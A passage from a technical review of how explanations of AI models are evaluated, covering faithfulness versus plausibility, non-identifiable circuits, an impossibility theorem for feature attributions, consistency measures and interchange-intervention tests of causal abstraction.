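# Evaluating the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Explanation Methods for AI Systems

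## Explanation methods, and what faithful, plausible and general mean

An explanation method takes an AI model, usually together with one of the model's inputs, and returns an account of why the model behaved as it did. Most such models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone with access to a network can read all of these numbers, but they explain almost nothing about its behavior. Engineers use explanations to find faults, users use them to decide how far to rely on an output, and the law requires them in some fields. In the United States, for example, a creditor that rejects a loan application must send the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to choose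 those reasons with an explanation method when a machine-learning model made the decision.

The applicant can judge whether the listed reasons sound sensible, but she cannot tell from the notice whether the model based its decision on them. Much of the difficulty in evaluating explanations arises because reasons can sound sensible even when the model did not use them.

### Kinds of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) applies several kinds of explanation to a single fact-checking example. In the example, a model must check a claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA against a passage that mentions Los Angeles County.

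A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output, so the explanation for an input with d parts is a list of d scores. Here the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA" might get the highest scores. Some methods compute the scores by deleting or masking a word and recording how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with small changes to the input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input and takes the scores from that model. Shapley methods average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

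A rationale is a subset of the input, without scores, offered as the reason for the output. Shanklin and colleagues note that people often make one from an attribution by keeping the k highest-scoring parts. With k = 3, the rationale in Sun's example would be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and it would no longer show how much each word mattered. Neither a rationale nor an attribution shows that the model matched "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is why some newer methods score pairs of phrases.

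Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour, and adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a puzzle as its running example. The input is two shapes and two faces, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One way to solve it is to work out whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compare the two results. Anyone who explains a network this way claims that it holds those two intermediate results somewhere and uses them.

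Three terms help describe how researchers test such a claim. An activation is the number that one unit in the network produces for a given input. Each layer turns one list of activations into the next. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as "the shapes match". Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the network to see how the output changes.

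Probing and ablation can both mislead. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the same answer as the three-step mechanism on every input. One of its internal variables records whether the shapes match. Another computes the final answer in one step from all four pictures, and the output copies that answer. A probe on the shape variable would detect without error whether the shapes match, although the output never depends on that variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that probes detect what a network encodes, which may not be what it uses. Ablating the shape variable would correctly show that it does not affect the output. But ablation can miss components that do matter, because networks often contain redundant pathways. When researchers disable the pathway that was producing the output, another can take over and leave the output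 unchanged.

The last kind of explanation is written in words. A language model checking the claim about the riots might write that they took place in Los Angeles, that Los Angeles County has more residents than any other county, and that the claim is therefore right. Such explanations can include facts that aren't in the input. Some systems predict first and explain afterwards, some write the explanation and then predict from it, and some produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, is also this kind of explanation, though Sun points out that researchers introduced it mainly to make models more accurate. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer.

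### The explanation and the method behind it

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the explanation as g = E(h), where h is the model and E the method. This notation prevents a common confusion between the faithfulness of a method and the faithfulness of a single explanation. Calling a method faithful is a claim about everything E returns, on every model and input to which someone might apply it, whereas calling an explanation faithful is a claim about one g, so good results for one don't establish the other.

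*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides the method further, into a step that extracts evidence from the model and an interpretation that gives the evidence a meaning. Its example is attention weights, numbers that many language models compute while combining information from different words. The weights are the evidence, and the claim that they show how important each word was to the output is an interpretation that someone has to supply. On this view, the weights can hardly be wrong, because the network did compute them, so any unfaithfulness comes from the interpretation. The paper also separates local explanations, which concern one input and its output, from global ones, which concern the whole model.

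Whatever its form, an explanation g describes only the model h. Oh and Jin stress this for scientific uses. Even if a model predicts a natural phenomenon very well and an explanation describes exactly how it does so, nature may work differently, because the model can rely on correlations that play no part in producing the outcomes. Claims about the phenomenon need theory or experiments beyond the model and its explanation.

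### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew together earlier usage in language processing research. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a component trained on human explanations to write its own. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the model's actual computation. They then imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will take the explanation for the model's reasoning.

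Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons that human annotators marked in advance also fails, because it rewards explanations for resembling what the model should have done, and explanations have to work for the model's mistakes too. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

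That argument leaves open what a positive test would look like. A network has no readily available reasoning process to compare with a description of it. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests researchers were using and identified three underlying assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that always make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a short decision tree standing in for a network, is also unfaithful wherever its predictions differ from the network's. The assumption is convenient but, taken strictly, false. The two circuits for the shapes-and-faces puzzle give the same answer on every input but compute it differently,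 so a method that correctly told them apart would be wrongly judged unfaithful.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ widely between inputs that are nearly the same and get the same output. One test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe adds a constant to every input value and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. One bad pair of inputs is enough for a method to fail such a test, but confirming that it passes would require checking a vast number of pairs. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, accordingly treat this stability as a precondition of faithfulness. It can't be sufficient, because a method that returned the same picture for every input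 would be perfectly stable.

Attributions rely on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. This assumption justifies the erasure test, in which researchers delete the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption, and the puzzle shows why one might not. Replacing one shape so that a matching pair no longer matches, or a mismatched pair now does, always flips the answer. A second replacement that restores the original match or mismatch flips it back, which separate scores for the four pictures cannot express.

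Since none of the assumptions holds strictly, a critic can nearly always find a counterexample to a method, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that doing so had become the norm in the literature. An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by degree. Researchers could grade a method by model and task, since it might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They could also grade it by region of the input space and rely on its explanations for some inputs only.

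Grading faithfulness requires a scale, though, and the definition does not supply one. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a common requirement with parts left unspecified. An evaluator still has to choose what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse the ranking of the same two explanations. Shanklin and colleagues also define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for an input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to its reasoning process. This difference matters for the two circuits, because the three-step description is exactly right about the behaviour of both but wrong about the inner workings of one.

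### Convincing and wrong, odd and right

An edge detector is software that traces the outlines in an image, without using a classifier. Given a photograph of a bird, it produces a neat drawing of a bird, which looks like a good explanation of why a classifier labelled the photograph "bird". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that an edge detector would do well on the Pointing Game, a popular test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object.

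For the opposite case, Wang and Wang built a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough to inspect. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the products are a faithful attribution by construction. The classifier got 79.51% of digits right, and its attributions scored 100% on the Pointing Game. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on the top left corner pixel, where there is no digit, so that it contributed most to every class's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell to zero, although the attributions were as faithful as before.

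The example proves Rizzo and colleagues' point about the test, but it is a little artificial. The corner adds the same amount to every class, so it never affects which digit wins. The attribution is therefore faithful to the scores but rather misleading about the choice between them, and the definition again leaves open which of these matters. A more natural example, which they also mention, is the well-known classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A faithful explanation would mark the snow and not the dog. Viewers would find that strange, which is useful because it shows an engineer what the classifier picked up in training. An explanation that marked the dog's face would satisfy viewers but hide the fault.

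Wang and Wang even say that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between the model and prior knowledge. Pinto and Paquette, who work on educational software, describe a model that labels a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem. They write that if the explanation is faithful, its implausibility is evidence of a problem in the model, which may have fitted noise in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with another part of their framework, which holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and therefore useful. The husky example suggests that this requirement is too strong, at least for engineers.

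A strange explanation may come from a strange model or from a bad method, and the strangeness alone doesn't show which. It can help diagnose a problem in the model only if there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful. Some oddities are also harmless, since a network may pick up real regularities that people don't notice.

### Two meanings of "implausible"

So far "implausible" has meant unconvincing to people. An explanation of a network can also be implausible because it is hard to believe given what researchers already know about how such networks work, whoever its audience is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes this idea from the Bayesian philosophy of science. Among the properties that should count for an explanation E, it lists P(E | B), the probability of E given background theory B. It distinguishes this from accuracy, the probability that E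 gives to the data it was fitted on, and from fruitfulness, the probability that E gives to data that arrived afterwards. This report calls P(E | B) prior plausibility, always with "prior", to distinguish it from plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Bayes' rule shows when it matters. For two rival explanations and data x,

P(E₁ | x, B) / P(E₂ | x, B) = [P(x | E₁) / P(x | E₂)] × [P(E₁ | B) / P(E₂ | B)],

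on the assumption that B bears on the data only through the explanations. If both fit the data equally well, the first factor on the right is 1 and the data have changed nothing. An explanation that was nine times as credible as its rival beforehand is nine times as credible afterwards. Equal fits are not a rare accident in this field; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that for common questions about networks the evidence does not single out one explanation, a failure of what statisticians call identifiability.

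*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a function that locates the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any network can be matched with any algorithm. A good match is then not evidence by itself, and the argument depends on whether networks store information in the way the function requires. Many researchers assume that networks store information linearly, roughly as directions in the space of activations, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. B is therefore in dispute, and two competent people may give the same account different prior plausibility.

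Explanations often have one kind of plausibility without the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses descriptions of a model's internal state in ordinary words, for instance that the model is deciding to soften bad news. It calls this description highly plausible but possibly unfaithful. Any reader can follow the description, but whether a network contains anything that deserves it is a hard question, and one for B. An account in terms of directions in activation space will convince few people outside the field, though it may be just what a specialist expected.

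### Four meanings of "generalises"

"Generalises" has even more meanings in this literature, and papers seldom say which one they intend.

Often the claim is that a method that worked on some inputs also works on others that played no part in fitting it. The new inputs may be held-out inputs, which researchers set aside from the same source, or out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in some systematic way. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) includes a test with held-out images. It randomly splits the images that show some behaviour into two halves, finds the most frequent explanations in each half, and divides the number that the halves share by the number that occur in either. A score of 1 means the same explanations came up in both halves, and 0 means the halves shared none. Two explanations that differ by a single concept count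 as different, so longer explanations score lower. A high score shows that the findings are not an accident of which images were used. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ignored the model altogether, as an edge detector does, could score just as high.

A different claim is that the content of an explanation holds for other inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the example of a landscape classifier. If "contains a zebra" explains why one picture got the label "savannah", then every picture with a zebra in it should get that label. The paper measures this by collecting all the inputs with the property and checking how uniform the model's predictions are for them. A picture of a zebra in a car park would be an informative case. Geiger and colleagues make a similar demand of mechanisms. If a child or a network solves the puzzle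 by checking two pairs for sameness and comparing the results, it should still solve it when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If it fails, the variable that seemed to represent "same" represented, at best, sameness within a limited range.

An explanation may also generalise by helping someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness this way. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and has to predict its output on a related input. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. This benefit is usually called simulatability, and its advantage is that anyone can measure it. But the three-step description of the puzzle would let an observer predict the answer-copying circuit's outputs without error, so an explanation can allow perfect prediction and still be wrong about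 what happens inside the model.

Finally, an explanation can generalise across readers. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one language model's chain of thought to others and counted how often they then reached the same answer. They first had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% to 66%, partly because models agreed on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 26% with reasoning from OpenThinker-7B, a smaller and weaker model. Pal and colleagues treat this kind of generalisation as related to faithfulness but separate from it. They are right to separate the two, because models can agree after reading unsound reasoning, and the measurement does not depend on how the model that wrote the reasoning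 reached its own answer.

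## Formal results: why many explanations can fit the same behaviour

Suppose a model answers "yes" when an input has feature B and "no" when it doesn't, ignoring feature A. In the test data, A and B always occur together. An evaluator who cannot see inside the model considers two explanations, "it uses A" and "it uses B". Both correctly predict the model's outputs on all 1,000 held-out inputs. The evaluator then alters 100 inputs so that each has exactly one of the two features. On these, "it uses B" predicts all 100 outputs correctly, while "it uses A" predicts none.

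Another million held-out inputs of the first kind would not have helped, because both explanations predict them equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that when two concepts inside a network vary together, more than one labelling fits the data, and only contrasts that break the link can distinguish between the labellings. The evaluator could build such contrasts here because she already suspected A. If the alternative had been a feature C that nobody had thought of, and the alterations had not separated C from B, the explanation "it uses C" would also have scored 100 out of 100.

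### Queries, admissible explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, turns this problem into a general framework. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model, whose job is to answer questions about the model correctly. Anyone evaluating explanations then has to make three choices. One is the distribution μ of queries, the questions that the explanation should answer, such as "what is the output on this input?" or "what would the output be if this internal value were 1?" Another is the class ℰ of admissible explanations, which might contain all linear probes or all small circuits. The last is the error measure D, which fixes how much a wrong answer counts. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

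L(e) = E[D(q(𝒞), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ.

Here 𝒞 is the model together with the inputs of interest, q(𝒞) is the true answer to the query, and Sₑ(q) is the answer e gives.

In the example, ℰ contains "it uses A" and "it uses B", and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If μ covers only the ordinary inputs, both explanations have a risk of 0. If μ is spread evenly over all 1,100 inputs, the risk of "it uses A" rises to 100/1,100, or about 0.09, while the risk of "it uses B" stays at 0.

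A task (a choice of μ, ℰ and D) is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest risk, ignoring differences the researcher declared unimportant in advance. The task with all 1,100 inputs is identifiable, but the one with only ordinary inputs is not. Identifiability therefore depends on the researcher's questions as well as the network, and collecting more answers to the same questions cannot make a task identifiable. When a task is not identifiable, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations. The evaluator with 1,000 ordinary inputs should report that the model uses A or B and that she cannot tell which from her data.

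Several familiar tests fit the scheme. Probe accuracy is one minus the risk when ℰ contains linear probes and D counts misclassifications. In another test, researchers swap internal values from another input into a network and measure how often it gives the output that an algorithm predicts. This rate, called interchange intervention accuracy, is also one minus the risk, with μ uniform over the possible swaps.

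The framework does not stop anyone from choosing a task that favours a preferred answer. If the evaluator admitted only "it uses A", that would be the only possible answer and would have zero risk on the ordinary inputs, but it would still be false. The paper recommends that researchers report such a restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption. When some admissible explanation answers every query correctly, dropping queries cannot break a tie and may add to it, because every explanation that survives a set of queries also survives any subset.

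### Four ways to fail

The paper separates four failures that researchers often group together as fragility. Estimation error comes from limited data, random seeds and missing statistical corrections. For example, if a feature C matches the model's output on 90% of inputs, the explanation "it uses C" has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes on ten inputs, but would almost certainly make some on 1,000. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in ℰ fits badly. In the shapes-and-faces puzzle, separate scores for the four pictures cannot express whether a pair matches, however much data there is. The paper measures this failure by the residual risk, which is the lowest risk that any member of ℰ can reach.

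Non-identifiability is the A-and-B problem, in which incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper describes it as the deepest of the four problems because ordinary statistical care does not remove it. The remaining problem is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations but report that the network computes it. One finding can have several of these problems at once. For example, the paper's demonstration on a language model with random weights combines estimation error with a mismatched claim.

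Non-identifiability has two sources. One is underspecification, where many explanations match the same inputs and outputs, or the same correlations in the activations, and the evidence is too limited to distinguish them. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

A small network from the paper's appendix shows why the second source needs a different remedy. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, here called P and Q, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A standard circuit test keeps some nodes, sets the rest to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. It does with P alone, with Q alone and with both, so three circuits tie at zero risk. A preference for small circuits leaves only P alone and Q alone. Because P and Q play identical roles, no preference that treats them alike can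 choose between these two circuits.

If the researcher now forces P to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only Q predicts 0 because it does not include P. Forcing Q to 1 rules out the circuit with only P in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes remains, and a researcher who preferred smaller circuits would have rejected it.

The paper therefore recommends restricting ℰ to address underspecification, for example by limiting how complex a probe may be, and using richer queries to address overdetermination, usually through more targeted interventions. This advice is better read as a rule of thumb. The A-and-B example looks like underspecification, but restricting ℰ would help only someone who already had a reason to exclude A, whereas the 100 altered inputs resolve the ambiguity. Choosing richer queries is easy in a network with two nodes, but in a large one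 the redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and the paper calls finding the right interventions an open problem.

### Realism and simplicity

Many researchers are realists about mechanisms, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability is a precondition of their claims. It does not try to refute realism itself. The network with P and Q supports both positions. It did work in a particular way, and the three-way tie came from a weak test, but nobody using only that test could have known how the network worked.

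Others would use simplicity, or explanatory virtues like those Ayonrinde and Jaburi list, to choose between explanations that fit equally well. In the framework, virtues either restrict ℰ or set prior probabilities over it, which represent prior plausibility. The paper accepts the virtues as legitimate but says they don't always single out one explanation, and cites the symmetry between P and Q as a case where they can't. It also cites an exhaustive search of small networks, which gives some idea of how many explanations can remain.

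### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if both use the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

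Researchers usually look for a mechanism either by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or by choosing an algorithm and then searching for neurons that implement it. Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first approach, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they took just two formulas for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, not counting redundant variants, including some for each formula.

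As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

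Many of the readings in these totals hardly differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 readings, and they fall into six groups of four. Within a group, every neuron has the same value on all four possible inputs. The readings differ only in what a gate would do with a pair of values that it never receives, such as whether a neuron computes "NOT P" or "Q AND NOT P" when P and Q are never both 0. This is the A-and-B problem inside the network, and a researcher might resolve some of it by forcing the missing pair of values. The differences between the six groups are more serious. For example, one neuron counts as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) if the threshold between low and high activations is −0.003, and as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) if the threshold is 0.321. So the largest counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, but even six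 is too many for a researcher who wants to report a single mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle which explanation to choose. They ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more node. They also accept that a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

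### Larger networks

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that a circuit isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for them in GPT-2, an early language model, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their main task gives the model a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model should continue with the other. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time when the rest of the network was set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with the penalty, average accuracy was 99.59% and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty,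 only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, so the penalty did not create the small overlap.

Chen and colleagues also prove that such circuits should exist under mild assumptions. If the connections' contributions to the output roughly add together, a large network has so many subsets of connections that some will have nearly the same total. A model that scores the right name comfortably above the alternatives will then give the same answer with any of these subsets.

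Chen and colleagues used a lenient test that only required the circuit to give the right name a higher probability than the other one, which guessing would achieve half the time. With a different search method, they compared this criterion with a stricter one that rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% under the lenient criterion and by 34% under the strict one. They attributed the greater agreement to connections that preserve the general output and have little to do with the task. Under the framework, it could instead reflect a more demanding error measure leaving fewer ties. The strict criterion still did not identify a unique circuit, since an overlap of 34% leaves substantial differences.

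Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The tests used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model has to get to "Simba" before it can answer "Scar". In 28 cases, copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the first-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce this effect alone. The 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and 4 of the other 13, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

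A circuit that passes such a test shows that a sufficient mechanism exists, but calling it *the* mechanism requires further assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists those needed when researchers copy activations between runs: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the copying does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. It notes that the original study of the two-name task did not state that its circuit was exhaustive.

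### An impossibility theorem for feature attributions

Feature attributions are a more modest kind of explanation than circuits, but users still infer from them how the model would behave on other inputs. A rejected loan applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would raise her chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be worthless for a large group of methods, including SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

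The theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its average output over a baseline, a set of reference inputs:

Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline.

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

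The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose that feature is income, and that two models both output 0.5 for an applicant and 0.3 on average over the baseline. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.2 in both. But near the applicant's income, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, as long as their outputs at incomes far from hers keep both averages at 0.3. Since the score is the same in both cases, she can't use it to tell which model she faces.

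Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a statistical test. A user has two hypotheses about how the output changes with a feature near x, and decides between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method and every rule she might use,

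specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true, since common baselines are the training data or an all-black image. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in each of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

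A guarantee for the least favourable model may have little bearing on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues add two kinds of evidence. For the very simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. For practical purposes, the experiments matter more than the theorem because they show that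 the failure isn't confined to models built to cause it.

Some questions about a model can still be answered despite this result. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. A user with a specific question can also test it directly on the model. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. With the same tolerances, one feature needs only five evaluations, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients under this limit on steepness.

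*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to other methods. It starts from the set of models that a user considers possible and removes those that disagree with the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it then limits what the remaining models could predict on a random sample of other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple, for instance that the gradients change slowly or the tree is shallow. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. They are compatible with the success of gradients for tiny changes, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain predictions at a distant point unless something limits how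 fast the slope can change.

### Consistency and sufficiency

If one explanation of one input proves so little, evaluators might compare explanations across many inputs. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz define faithfulness in this way. Their explainer e gives each input x a property as the reason for the output f(x). Both of their measures are the probability that another input gets the same output. Sufficiency, the measure behind the zebra example, covers every input that has the property, and consistency covers only those with the same explanation:

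consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)),

sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | the property e(x) holds for x′).

If a picture contains both a zebra and a baobab tree, and its explanation is "contains a baobab tree", the picture is included when measuring the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" but not when measuring its consistency. (In removal tests, "sufficiency" means a different score, based on deleting words.) Averaging either measure over inputs gives a score for the whole explainer.

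In the A-and-B example, suppose one explainer always reports whether A is present and another whether B is. Each explanation is then given to exactly the inputs that have the property it reports, so consistency and sufficiency coincide. Both explainers score a perfect 1 on the 1,000 ordinary inputs and also on the 100 altered inputs, where "it uses A" made no correct predictions. Every altered input with A present lacks B and gets the output "no", so the outputs within that group are uniform. The measures check only whether inputs with the same explanation get the same output, not whether the explanation would lead a reader to expect that output.

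Mixing the two kinds of input does give the explainers different scores. Suppose that half of the ordinary inputs have both features and half have neither, and that A is present in half of the altered ones. Of the 550 inputs with A, 500 get "yes" and 50 get "no". The explainer that reports A then scores (500² + 50²)/550², or about 0.83, and the one that reports B still scores 1. The result therefore depends on which inputs the evaluator includes, as Dasgupta and colleagues stress. They divided a census dataset into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains outputs by simple rules, had the highest consistency in one population, and SHAP had the highest in the other.

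SHAP also shows that perfect consistency can mean little. Its scores always add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs, and its consistency is 1 by construction. Bilodeau and colleagues used this same property, called completeness, to show that SHAP can do no better than guessing about nearby inputs. Neither measure can distinguish the two circuits for the shapes-and-faces puzzle, because both are defined only in terms of f and e.

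Even these limited measures can be hard to estimate, because an evaluator learns nothing about an explanation that appears only once. Dasgupta and colleagues tested four explainers on a linear classifier of film reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the classifier scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting every word scored 0 on both because no two reviews shared an explanation, although its true score was 1 by definition. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that two explainers can give the same explanations on every finite sample while one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an outside auditor who collects decisions and their explanations and checks them for consistency. When inputs have many features, the auditor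 can need so many queries that users have no practical way to rule out that the provider made the explanations up.

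## Experiments matching networks to algorithms: held-out success without the mechanism

A researcher with access to a network's internals can do more than an outside auditor, because she can change internal values and see how the output responds. Causal abstraction uses this access to test whether the network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher makes matching changes inside the algorithm and the network, and if the two respond alike, she concludes that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as a general account of what it takes to implement a computation, for brains as well as artificial networks.

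### One swap, worked by hand

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines the method on several tasks, including two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm, roughly the one children learn at school, adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits come to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the ones digits come to 11, the tens digits to 8 and the carry is 1, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the ones digits come to 9, so the carry is 0. If only the carry in the first sum is replaced with the carry from the second, the tens digit drops from 9 to 8 and the algorithm outputs 81. Since 81 is the wrong answer to 27 + 64, a network is unlikely to give it unless the corresponding change inside the network had the predicted effect.

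To test a language model in this way, the researcher gives it 18 + 11 and records the activations at one layer. She then gives it 27 + 64, replaces the part of the same layer's activations that holds the carry with the recorded values, and lets the model finish. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and it succeeds if the model outputs 81.

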